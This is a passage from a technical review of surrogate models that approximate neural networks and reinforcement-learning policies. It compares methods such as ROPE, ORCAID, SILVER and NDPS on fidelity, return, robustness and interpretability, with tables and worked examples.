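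| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest-income group, the surrogate predicts prices better than the network because its error rose by only 17%, while the network's rose by 79%. The surrogate's fidelity is the same there as on ordinary data. Fidelity measures only the distance between the two models, so it does not show when the network becomes less accurate.

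In the lowest-income group, fidelity falls by more than half, while the surrogate's error against the actual prices falls slightly. Eshbaugh takes the low score as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. Some of the fall may come from the formula, since R² drops when the network's outputs vary less, even if the error stays the same. Reporting the squared difference between the models alongside λ would separate the two explanations.

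This study covers regression rather than a policy, so a prediction about one house has no effect on the next, but a surrogate that drives a car determines which states come next. The linearity score could also be used on a policy with continuous actions, but it would not show whether the surrogate could keep the car under control.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fit linear surrogates to actual policies. Their method, EXPLAIN, needs only a fixed record of the teacher's episodes and its Q-values, so it does not have to consult the teacher again as DAgger does. It uses the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is zero or negative when the teacher always takes its best action. The fitting procedure maximises

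(average over d(π) of Σ g(a|s)·A(s,a)) − η · (squared differences between action probabilities)

where g(a|s) is the probability that the surrogate gives to action a, the sum runs over the actions, and η sets the balance. The first term penalises mistakes by how much reward they lose, and the second penalises every departure from the teacher.

In the pendulum task, the agent had 100 numbered actions, and several of them produced the same force. Behaviour cloning penalises the surrogate for choosing a different number from the teacher's, even when the force is identical. Cloning still got close to the teacher's return, and adding the advantage term raised the average return and reduced its spread. On a version of MountainCar with 50 levels of force, cloning alone was enough.

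Dispoto and colleagues also fitted a surrogate to an agent that traded a financial asset. Its weights amounted to a rule to buy if the volume on offer to buy at the best price exceeds the volume on offer to sell, and to sell short if it is smaller. The rule makes a profit when there are no transaction costs. However, the teacher's importance scores showed that it relied heavily on most of its features. A change to one of the other features might therefore alter the teacher's action but not the surrogate's. The study compares trading profits and does not test for this. Dispoto and colleagues name the limited expressiveness of linear models as a key weakness of their approach.

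### Fitting a surrogate to the worst case

A surrogate can match its teacher perfectly and still depend on the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are perfectly correlated in the data. The teacher outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero, so they agree 100% of the time. If the two features become independent and each is positive half the time, agreement drops to 50%. This is a coverage gap in its simplest form, because the original data contained no cases that would reveal which feature the teacher used.

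Their remedy, called ROPE, is to choose the surrogate whose worst error over a set of shifts is smallest. Let δ be a vector that moves every input by the same amount, Δ the set of allowed shifts, and ℓ a measure of error. The objective is

minimise over g: max over δ in Δ of E[ℓ(g(x+δ), f(x+δ))]

Finding the worst shift of the whole dataset is hard, so they minimise a larger quantity instead:

minimise over g: E[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x+δ), f(x+δ))]

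Here each input gets its own worst shift. The resulting average is at least as high as it would be with one common shift, so keeping it small also keeps the original quantity small.

The set Δ limits how far each feature can move and how far all of them can move in total. With limits of 1 and 2, for example, two features can move by 1 each or four features by 0.5 each. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose this kind of set because people often use explanations to work out what would happen if a few features changed.

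The second objective is the one used in adversarial training, which makes a classifier resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes in its inputs. Adversarial training compares the model's output with the correct label, while ROPE compares it with the teacher's output. For a linear surrogate, each training step works like this:

1. Take an input x and calculate how the error would change if each feature moved slightly.
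2. Treat the error as linear in the shift, and solve a small linear program to find the worst shift that Δ allows.
3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the error at the shifted input.

For surrogates made of rules, which have no gradients, ROPE tries a sample of random shifts and uses the worst.

The method guarantees a limit on how differently the surrogate and the teacher respond to a change in one feature. If the outputs are numbers and the average worst-case error is at most ε, their responses to a change that Δ allows differ by at most 2ε on average. The surrogate in the two-feature example has no such guarantee. Its output changes when x₁ alone moves past zero, while the teacher's stays the same.

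Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset contained two groups, such as defendants from two states. They fitted the surrogates on one group and measured how well each agreed with a five-layer neural network on both. The comparison included LIME, SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features) and MUSE (which builds one global set of rules). For both LIME and SHAP, they combined several local models into a global one. The table gives agreement on the group used for fitting, then on the other group.

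| Surrogate | Bail | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several linear models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
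| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The single robust linear model lost the least fidelity, at most 3.3% of its original value. But a small drop can just reflect low initial fidelity, and this model started so low that it did no better than LIME on the second group in any of the three datasets.

On the bail data, the ordinary fidelity of ROPE's single robust linear model was 18 percentage points below LIME's. The robust objective explains only part of this gap, because LIME used several linear models and ROPE used one. The comparison did not include a single ordinary linear model fitted to the same network, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the robust objective.

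The rule sets give a better idea of how much ordinary fidelity is lost by making a model robust, although MUSE's were not necessarily the same size as ROPE's. On the student data, ROPE's single rule set was one point lower than MUSE's in ordinary fidelity and 12 points higher on the second group. On the bail data, it was 11 points lower in ordinary fidelity and only two points higher on the second group. ROPE did best with several models, one for each cluster of similar people. These versions matched or beat LIME on the original group in every dataset, and beat it on the second group by 7 to 14 points.

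Lakkaraju and colleagues also checked whether the surrogates recovered the right structure. They trained a linear classifier on one group of defendants to serve as the teacher, then fitted surrogates to it using data from the other group. The distance between the surrogate's weights and the teacher's was 2.69 for ROPE's single linear model, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the teacher was a collection of linear models, the distance rose to 4.73 for the single robust model, compared with 2.93 for the version with several models. Training against the worst case helped to identify the right features, but a single linear model still could not represent a collection of them.

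None of these teachers is a policy, and the two groups of people do not depend on the surrogate's outputs. A surrogate that controls an agent can drift further from its training data at every step and may leave any set Δ its designers chose in advance.

### A linear rule for each region

Several linear models suit neural policies particularly well. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, such a network is a linear function of its input, so enough linear pieces can reproduce it exactly.

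*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin et al., 2023) converts ReLU controllers with discrete actions into equivalent decision trees. Verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. Because the tree is equivalent to the network, proofs about the tree also apply to the network, and the two agree however the state is perturbed. But an exact copy has to keep all the detail that affects the network's actions, so it may be too large to read.

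*Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) establishes a similar equivalence for a classical controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. It fits trees with a linear formula in each leaf on a uniform grid of states. This leaves no large region unsampled, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features.

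Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, aim for a small approximation instead. Their method fits a few linear rules to a policy with continuous actions, in four stages:

1. It runs the teacher, groups the visited states into clusters, and samples new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres. The teacher supplies the action for each sampled state.
2. It splits the state space with a hyperplane, a condition of the form w·x ≤ b that can combine all the features. It looks for the split that leaves the smallest squared error after fitting a linear rule on each side, then repeats the process within each part.
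3. It merges neighbouring regions when one linear rule fits both about as well, and removes features that contribute little.
4. It runs the surrogate, collects states where its action differs substantially from the teacher's, and refits with those states added, as in DAgger.

Clustering keeps the most frequently visited states from dominating the fit. Without it, a surrogate for a pole-balancing policy would be accurate mainly when the pole is near upright.

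The surrogate for a MountainCar policy with continuous force had two linear rules. In one region the force is 0.8x + 0.4, and in the other it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where position x and velocity v are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the surrogate pushes the car right in the first region and left in the second. It performed as well as the network.

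Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees, which give a constant action in each leaf, and with Cubist, an older method that fits linear rules but tests one feature at a time. All the methods used DAgger. Each cell below gives the return as a percentage of the teacher's, 1,000 times the mean squared error on test data, and the size (the number of coefficients and conditions). Errors are comparable only within a row because action ranges differ between tasks.

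| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 98% / 17 / 24 | 97% / 22 / 49 | 99% / 20 / 185 |
| Pendulum | 92% / 24 / 59 | 95% / 21 / 250 | 93% / 37 / 1,625 |
| LunarLander | 90% / 71 / 316 | 88% / 64 / 1,161 | 39% / 102 / 4,099 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84% / 15 / 19 | 82% / 8 / 27 | 85% / 7 / 848 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% / 12 / 146 | 69% / 12 / 1,595 | 5% / 42 / 4,147 |
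| Reacher (a robot arm) | 80% / 3 / 457 | 81% / 2 / 4,820 | 56% / 7 / 3,328 |
| Swimmer | 90% / 59 / 62 | 101% / 36 / 2,761 | 95% / 58 / 2,384 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 89% / 51 / 720 | 86% / 46 / 850 | 17% / 56 / 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% / 51 / 3,215 | 85% / 42 / 7,500 | 47% / 72 / 6,032 |

ORCAID's surrogates were the smallest of the three on every task, but not the most faithful. Cubist had a lower error on seven of the nine tasks and the same rounded error on one. ORCAID's advantage over Cubist is therefore its smaller size, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe it as more accurate than the existing methods. RuleFit, a fourth method that combines rules into one linear model, had a lower return than ORCAID on all nine tasks.

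The table also shows that average error predicts control performance poorly. On Hopper, the tree's error was only about 10% higher than ORCAID's, but its return was 17% of the teacher's, compared with 89% for ORCAID. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error but very different returns. Test-set error can't measure what happens when a surrogate's small mistakes change the states it encounters next.

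Lopez-Miguel and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without DAgger, the swimmer's return fell from 90% to 72%, while the pendulum's stayed at 92%. Replacing the linear rules with constants lowered the pendulum's return from 92% to 78% and the swimmer's from 90% to 83%. Reducing the noise to a third of its usual level lowered each task's return by at most two points at the same depth. However, these returns came from ordinary episodes, where extra coverage has less chance to help. The comparison does not show how faithful the surrogates stay when the dynamics or starting states change.

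The standard deviation of the noise also varied, from 15% of each feature's range on the simpler tasks to 2% on Hopper and 1% on half-cheetah. The surrogates for the more complex robots were therefore fitted to data close to the teacher's usual path.

Adding more noise can create impossible states. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tested this on census records with features such as age, working hours and capital gains. About 73% of the samples made with random noise broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. A surrogate fitted to such samples may use some of its limited capacity to match the teacher on inputs that cannot occur.

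ORCAID's rules also helped to find weaknesses in the teachers. The swimmer's body is symmetric, so a good policy should handle mirror-image positions in corresponding ways. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took a rule from the surrogate, reflected the region in which it applied, and let it override the network in the reflected region. This improved the swimmer's return in 61% of trials, by up to 4.2%. Because the network controlled the swimmer everywhere else, the improvement is evidence of a weakness in the network itself. A surrogate can be useful in this way without being perfectly faithful, as long as it suggests a change worth testing on the teacher.

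### A tree that balanced the pole but chattered

A cart-pole experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* shows a failure that does not show up in offline fidelity or return. The teacher was a neural network that could apply any force between −3 and 3. The surrogate was a depth-7 decision tree with a constant force in each leaf.

The study made the teacher easier for the tree to imitate in two ways. It added noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so the data included near-falls and the teacher's recoveries from them. Unlike noise added directly to the state, this produces only states the system can physically reach. The study also gave the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A split on this feature is a diagonal line in the original state space, like the ones ORCAID searches for, except that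 a person chose its direction in advance.

The study shows the close match on recorded states in a plot but gives no number for it. When the tree controlled the cart, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, so it was a perfect copy as measured by return. But it switched rapidly between left and right, the behavior described earlier and called chattering, and the pole swung from side to side instead of settling. The study reports swings of about 0.5 radians each way, which can't be right, since an episode fails at 0.209.

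A tree can match a network closely and still chatter. Suppose the network's force varies evenly between −3 and 3, and a tree replaces it with eight equal steps. Each step is 0.75 wide, so the mean squared error is 0.75²/12, or about 0.047. The variance of the network's force is 6²/12 = 3, which gives an R² of 0.98. But the tree's outputs closest to zero are −0.375 and 0.375. When the pole is almost upright and the network hardly pushes, the tree still has to push with a force of at least 0.375, and when the pole crosses the vertical, the tree pushes it back.

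The real tree could have up to 128 leaves, so its steps may have been finer, but the mechanism is the same. The tree underfits because a constant in each leaf cannot reproduce a force that fades smoothly to zero. The average error is too small to make this noticeable, and the return doesn't reflect it because the reward depends only on keeping the pole up. Counting how often the force changes sign would reveal it. On a physical machine, the difference would also show up as wear.

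The study suggests smoothing the tree's output with a filter. Another option is to use linear rules in the leaves, which let the force shrink gradually within a region, although the force can still jump at the borders.

A simple model can replace a network without chattering. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), a network lifted the end of a five-link robot arm with erratic, jerky control. Trees with nonlinear rules moved the arm more smoothly and performed better from random starting positions. The trees were good replacements for the network, but as descriptions of it they missed its jerky control.

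## Atari surrogates tested by agreement, return and edited features

The surrogates for cart-pole and MountainCar received the same few numbers as their teachers. An Atari agent usually receives the screen itself as tens of thousands of pixel values, and a tree that splits on single pixels would be unreadable. Researchers therefore turn each screen into a short list of features and fit the surrogate to those.

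### From pixels to features

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, find the objects on the screen automatically. Their program takes the most common colour as the background and groups adjacent pixels of the same colour into sprites, the small images that make up a game's graphics. It records each sprite's position and calculates its velocity from successive frames. A decision tree then learns to predict the teacher's action from these positions and velocities. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, the top three levels of the tree all concern the paddle, so a reader can follow the rule.

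*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* uses an image-processing network to compress four stacked frames into 16 numerical features. One of its decision trees for Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game with pellets to eat and ghosts to avoid, chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. None of the features has a known meaning, which the study lists as a limitation.

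Both approaches lose something. A surrogate can't respond to anything that its features leave out. Suppose many screens give the same feature values x, and the teacher fires in 70% of them and waits in the rest. The surrogate has to do the same thing in all of them, so it can agree with the teacher in at most 70%. In general,

best possible agreement = average over x of max over a of P(teacher chooses a | x)

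No tree can exceed this limit, however deep. Low agreement can therefore come from the features alone, as it largely did for the drones whose trees used only raw observations.

Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that the full set of sprites contains the same information as the frame, but the form of that information also matters. The Boxing tree agreed with its teacher in only 58% of states from new runs, and they suggest this is because no feature gives one boxer's position relative to the other's.

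The 16 learned features have the opposite problem. The network that computes them is part of the policy, so the surrogate receives much of the same information as the teacher's later layers. However, it then describes only those layers, and does not explain how the teacher recognises a ghost or why it might respond oddly to some pattern of pixels.

### How SILVER chooses its training states

SILVER relies on Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among the features of a state. Let v(C) be the policy's average output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

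φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all sets C of the other features. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when feature i appears. Each state gets one such value per feature.

The surrogate's inputs are the 16 features, not their Shapley values. SILVER uses the Shapley values to pick the states for fitting:

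1. It records 1,000 episodes and computes the 16 Shapley values for each sampled state.
2. It sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values fall together.
3. For each pair of clusters, it finds the state that lies most nearly halfway between their centres.
4. It asks the teacher which action it takes in that state, which is the "RL-guided labelling". The original SILVER, built for two actions, inferred the label from the clusters.
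5. It fits a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the resulting states.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, while RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. The surrogates were thus fitted to only 36 or 153 states, all chosen because they were borderline. This leaves large gaps in coverage. For example, the logistic regression for one Ms. Pac-Man teacher has formulas for only four actions, so it can never choose the other five.

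Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) drop this selection in *ReShap*, a follow-up to that study. They fit the same three kinds of surrogate to all the states the teacher visited, and use Shapley values only to explain the results.

### When agreement and return point in different directions

Both studies trained their teachers with DQN, which estimates Q-values, and with PPO and A2C, which adjust action probabilities directly. In the SILVER study, a logistic regression imitating the PPO teacher in Ms. Pac-Man reached 82.9% agreement but played poorly. A tree imitating the DQN teacher in RoadRunner reached 54.7% agreement but slightly outplayed its teacher.

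A surrogate can agree closely with its teacher and still play poorly, as in the "always left" example, because a single wrong action, such as a turn into a ghost, can lose most of the later reward. The five missing actions may also have contributed to the poor play. If the teacher occasionally needs one of them to get round a corner, the surrogate fails there every time, yet its agreement hardly changes.

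A surrogate can play well despite low agreement with its teacher for two reasons. Some of RoadRunner's 18 actions may have the same effect in a given state, for example if firing makes no difference there, and a mismatch between two such actions doesn't reduce the return. The teacher may also make mistakes. The loss from a mismatch, V(s) − Q(s,a), is negative when action a is better than the teacher's choice, so the surrogate can gain reward by departing from the teacher. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, someone who used this tree to predict the teacher's next action would be wrong almost half the time.

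Qian and colleagues used far more training data and still found that the two measures can disagree. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's. LunarLander's state consists of eight physical quantities, so it needs no image processing.

| Game | Teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
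| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

In LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN teacher in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, but the logistic regression's return was more than four times as high as the tree's. The −1,471% in that row suggests that the teacher's return was small, which would exaggerate all three return percentages.

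The linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, even though action numbers are only labels. If the evidence is split between actions 2 and 4, the regression picks action 3, which may be an unrelated move.

The table leaves out the A2C teachers for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 in Ms. Pac-Man and 278,159 in RoadRunner). Any surrogate agrees with such a teacher 100% of the time. Less extreme cases also inflate agreement. In the tree for the PPO teacher in Ms. Pac-Man, one leaf covers 76,141 states, and the teacher took action 7 in 99.7% of them. Agreement is more informative when compared with the score of a surrogate that always picks the most common action.

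Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the network. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view because they want to explain the network. They argue that methods such as VIPER favour reward over consistency with the teacher, and report that VIPER's explanations succeeded only about 40% of the time on one task in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their own method subtracts a penalty from the reward,

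U(s) − η · (π(a|s) − g(a|s))²

where U is the discounted return and η sets the weight on disagreement. They report better play and better consistency than the methods they compared it with on three StarCraft II tasks.

The SILVER study also tested whether people could follow a surrogate. Thirty participants with training in reinforcement learning worked out by hand what the Ms. Pac-Man tree would do in four states, then rated their trust in it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so the scores do not measure how well the tree matches the teacher. Qian and colleagues report a version with 50 participants. Those participants were probably reading the older tree, because the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which that tree uses, while the new tree begins with feature 13.

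### Changing the features a surrogate depends on

A surrogate can agree with its teacher on every recorded state and still depend on a different feature, as the two-feature example from Lakkaraju and colleagues showed. Sieusahai and Guzdial tested for this by editing the features that mattered most to the surrogate and checking whether the teacher's action changed.

Their teachers were Rainbow agents, which combine several improvements to DQN, trained on 13 Atari games. They varied each run by making the agent wait for a different number of steps at the start. They fitted the trees on runs with waits of 0 to 24 steps and tested them on waits of 25 to 29. For the editing test, they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees and took 200 states from one of the recorded runs. For each state, the test works like this:

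1. Rank the sprites by their Shapley values for the surrogate's prediction, and take the top 10%.
2. Follow the first three splits of each tree to divide the recorded states into eight groups, and draw one state from each group. This gives 800 states.
3. Copy the values for the top sprites from each of these states into the original, which gives 800 edited versions.
4. Keep the version that most reduces the surrogate's support for its original action.
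5. Give that version to the teacher and check whether it still chooses the same action.

The search never queries the teacher, so it can't select edits for their effect on the teacher. On average, the teacher's action changed in 72% of cases. The table shows seven of the 13 games. In the runs with repeats, the game had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action.

| Game | Agreement in new runs | Agreement in new runs with repeats | Teacher's action changed by edit |
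|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% | 92.8% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| Gopher | 98.1% | 83.4% | 46.8% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 66.9% | 40.6% |

Across all 13 games, agreement in new runs averaged about 92% without repeats and 82% with them. The runs without repeats may be an easy test, since runs that differ only in the initial wait can pass through many of the same states.

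Gopher and Breakout have almost the same agreement without repeats, but the edits changed the teacher's action twice as often in Breakout. This suggests that the Breakout surrogate is better at identifying what its teacher responds to, a difference that agreement doesn't show.

However, the 72% is hard to interpret because Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report how often the teacher's action changes after equally large edits to sprites that matter little to the surrogate's predictions. Some teachers might change their action after almost any edit. The Boxing results raise this concern, because the surrogate predicts the teacher poorly there, yet the edits changed the teacher's action 86% of the time. The test also counts any change of action as a success, even if the new action is not the one the surrogate predicts.

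The edited screen may also be impossible. The copied values come from one real state, so they fit each other, but they may not fit the rest of the screen. For example, the ball could end up inside an intact block. The teacher never saw such a screen in training, so its action may change because the screen is strange, not because the ball's position matters in normal play. A disagreement between the surrogate and teacher on that screen may be irrelevant to any game the agent will play.

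Qian and colleagues warn that simply masking features can create unfamiliar states and make attributions unreliable. To calculate v(C), they instead hold the features in C fixed and average the policy's output over real states in which those values occur. But this brings back the problem that editing was meant to solve.

Suppose a ball and its shadow are always on the same side of the screen, and each side is equally common. A policy outputs 1 when the ball is on the right and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. Consider a screen with both on the right. In real states, the shadow's side always matches the ball's, so v, the expected output given the known features, is 1 for either feature alone and for both together. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although the policy ignores the shadow. Letting the two vary independently would correctly give the ball 0.5 and the shadow 0,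 but the calculation would use screens that never occur.

### Benchmarks for fidelity and stability

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to test an explanation by removing the features or states identified as critical and measuring how much the agent's performance falls. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around similar tests, with six games and seven methods that score each feature's importance. The paper's own method, TabularSHAP, fits an ensemble of trees to the agent's actions and computes Shapley values for the ensemble, so it explains the agent through a surrogate.

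The benchmark has four measures of fidelity and one of stability. The table compares TabularSHAP on cart-pole with integrated gradients, which works directly on the neural network.

| Measure | What it records | Better | TabularSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Share of actions unchanged when important features are set to zero | Low | 0.134 | 0.260 |
| AUM | Share of actions unchanged when unimportant features are set to zero | High | 0.960 | 0.837 |
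| PGI | Change in output when important features receive slight noise | High | 0.452 | 0.654 |
| PGU | Change in output when unimportant features receive slight noise | Low | 0.522 | 0.311 |
| RIS | Largest relative change in the explanation for a small relative change in the input | Low | 30.7 | 13.7 |

A method's rank for fidelity depends on how the features are edited. TabularSHAP does better on the two measures that set features to zero and worse on the two that add noise. Adding noise to the features it rates as unimportant changes the network's output more than adding noise to those it rates as important. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that perturbations introduce, but setting features to zero is also a perturbation, and in cart-pole a zero describes a specific state, either a centred cart or an upright pole.

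Stability is also separate from faithfulness. An explanation that never changes has a perfect RIS of 0 even if it is wrong, and a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly where the teacher switches actions.

The benchmark's results for Pong show how much unrealistic screens can distort these tests. For each of the five methods tested on images, setting the unimportant pixels to zero left the action unchanged only 15% to 17% of the time, averaged over different amounts of masking. Choosing at random among Pong's six actions would match about 17% of the time, so the masking seems to disrupt the agent whichever pixels it removes. This makes a control especially important for Sieusahai and Guzdial's result in Pong, where edits to important sprites changed the action 93% of the time.

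TabularSHAP did help find a fault. In the action game Naraka: Bladepoint, bots attacked twice before a special move, where expert players attack once. The method attributed the delay to an input that marked the move as unavailable, and engineers traced the input to a bug. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert sequence. This is good evidence that the input mattered, because the engineers changed it in the real game.

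A stricter kind of test checks whether an explanation predicts the effect of an edit, not just whether there is one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out one such measure, called infidelity:

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here, I is the change to the input, φ·I is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. For a linear surrogate, φ is its list of weights. The evaluator chooses the distribution of edits to average over.

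*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to explanations in words. Its benchmark uses Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. It tests three policies trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy's decision and writes five predictions, each of which pairs an edit to the game state with the action the policy should then take. The benchmark makes each edit, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions.

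The best existing method scored 0.20. A language model with no access to the policy scored 0.14, although its answers were rated almost perfect for fluency. Kim and colleagues raised the score to 0.46 by splitting each draft explanation into claims, testing the claims on edited states and removing those that failed. When the model reconsidered its draft without running tests, it scored only 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests.

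Their benchmark still has some of the Atari test's weaknesses. Some edits may be invalid, and each explanation gets its own set of edits, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier edits. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of edited states. This would be straightforward for a global surrogate because it gives an action for any state. The evaluator could give the surrogate and the teacher the same reachable edited states and measure how often their actions agree.

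## Programs distilled from driving and navigation policies

Most surrogates described so far choose an action from the current state alone. A programmatic policy is a short program that turns sensor readings into actions, and can also use past readings, loops and memory. Its designers first define a small language for the task, which limits the programs a search can produce.

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues distilled programs from neural networks that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The driver receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

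### A steering program in one line

In this language, a program uses conditions to switch between PID controllers (short for proportional-integral-derivative). These are standard engineering controllers that push a sensor reading towards a target. Each one computes

action = c₁·P + c₂·I + c₃·D

P is the target minus the latest reading, I is the sum of that difference over the last five readings, and D is the previous reading minus the latest one.

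The steering program for the Aalborg track reads the car's distance from the centre line, with a target of 0. Its proportional (P), integral (I) and derivative (D) coefficients are 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. If the last five readings are 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, the car is drifting outwards, and P contributes −0.097, I contributes −0.02 and D contributes about −0.50. D, which responds to the drift, makes up about four-fifths of the correction, so the program mainly steers against sideways movement and only gently back towards the centre.

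The acceleration program reads the engine speed. Its target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. Together, the two programs use two of the 29 sensors.

The same method also produced a program for cart-pole. It pushes left if the sum of the cart's recent positions is greater than the pole's angular velocity, and right otherwise. The best cart-pole result was an average of 183 steps out of 200, compared with 198 for the network. The program never reads the pole's angle, so changing only the angle would not change its action, but it might change the network's, because the network receives all four state variables.

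### How NDPS finds a program

The method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), adapts DAgger to programs. It starts with a trained network and works as follows:

1. The network drives one lap, and NDPS records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. NDPS finds several programs that imitate this record closely, tries each of them on the track, and starts from the one with the highest reward.
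3. As in DAgger, the current program drives a lap, and NDPS adds the sensor readings to the record with the network's action for each.
4. NDPS generates programs with a structure similar to the current one, fits their numbers, and keeps the one closest to the network over the whole record.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The distance in step 4 is

d(g, π) = Σ ‖g(h) − π(h)‖

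where the sum runs over the recorded histories h of sensor readings. NDPS uses this distance to guide the search, but it uses reward to decide where to start and when to stop. If two programs have lap times within a second of each other, it picks the one with fewer conditions. Verma and colleagues say that they want the program with the highest reward, not a perfect match to the network. The final program is therefore not necessarily the most faithful one that the search could have found.

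The experiments used networks trained on two tracks and removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Each search had twelve hours to find a program that could finish the race.

| Driver | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS program without conditions | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without a network | 2:07 | None found |
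| NDPS without the states from step 3 | None found | None found |
| NDPS without the PID template | None found | None found |

Without step 3, NDPS has the same coverage gap as behaviour cloning. The last row shows how much people contributed. The researchers supplied the idea of driving with PID controllers, so its presence in the program is not evidence that the network does anything similar.

The programs also steer very differently from the networks. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program. This puts a rough limit on fidelity. If two sets of outputs on the same states have standard deviations σ(π) and σ(g), their mean squared difference is at least (σ(π) − σ(g))², and so

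R² ≤ 1 − (1 − σ(g)/σ(π))²

With these figures, R² could be at most about 0.39. The limit is approximate because each driver's standard deviation comes from its own race, and the two races pass through different states. Even so, someone who used the program to predict the network's steering would expect the steering to vary much less than it does.

### A better driver can be a worse surrogate

Verma and colleagues then ran the programs and networks on four tracks that neither had driven before.

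| Trained on | Tested on | Program's lap time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 1:41 | Crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:52 | Crashed after 1,902 m |
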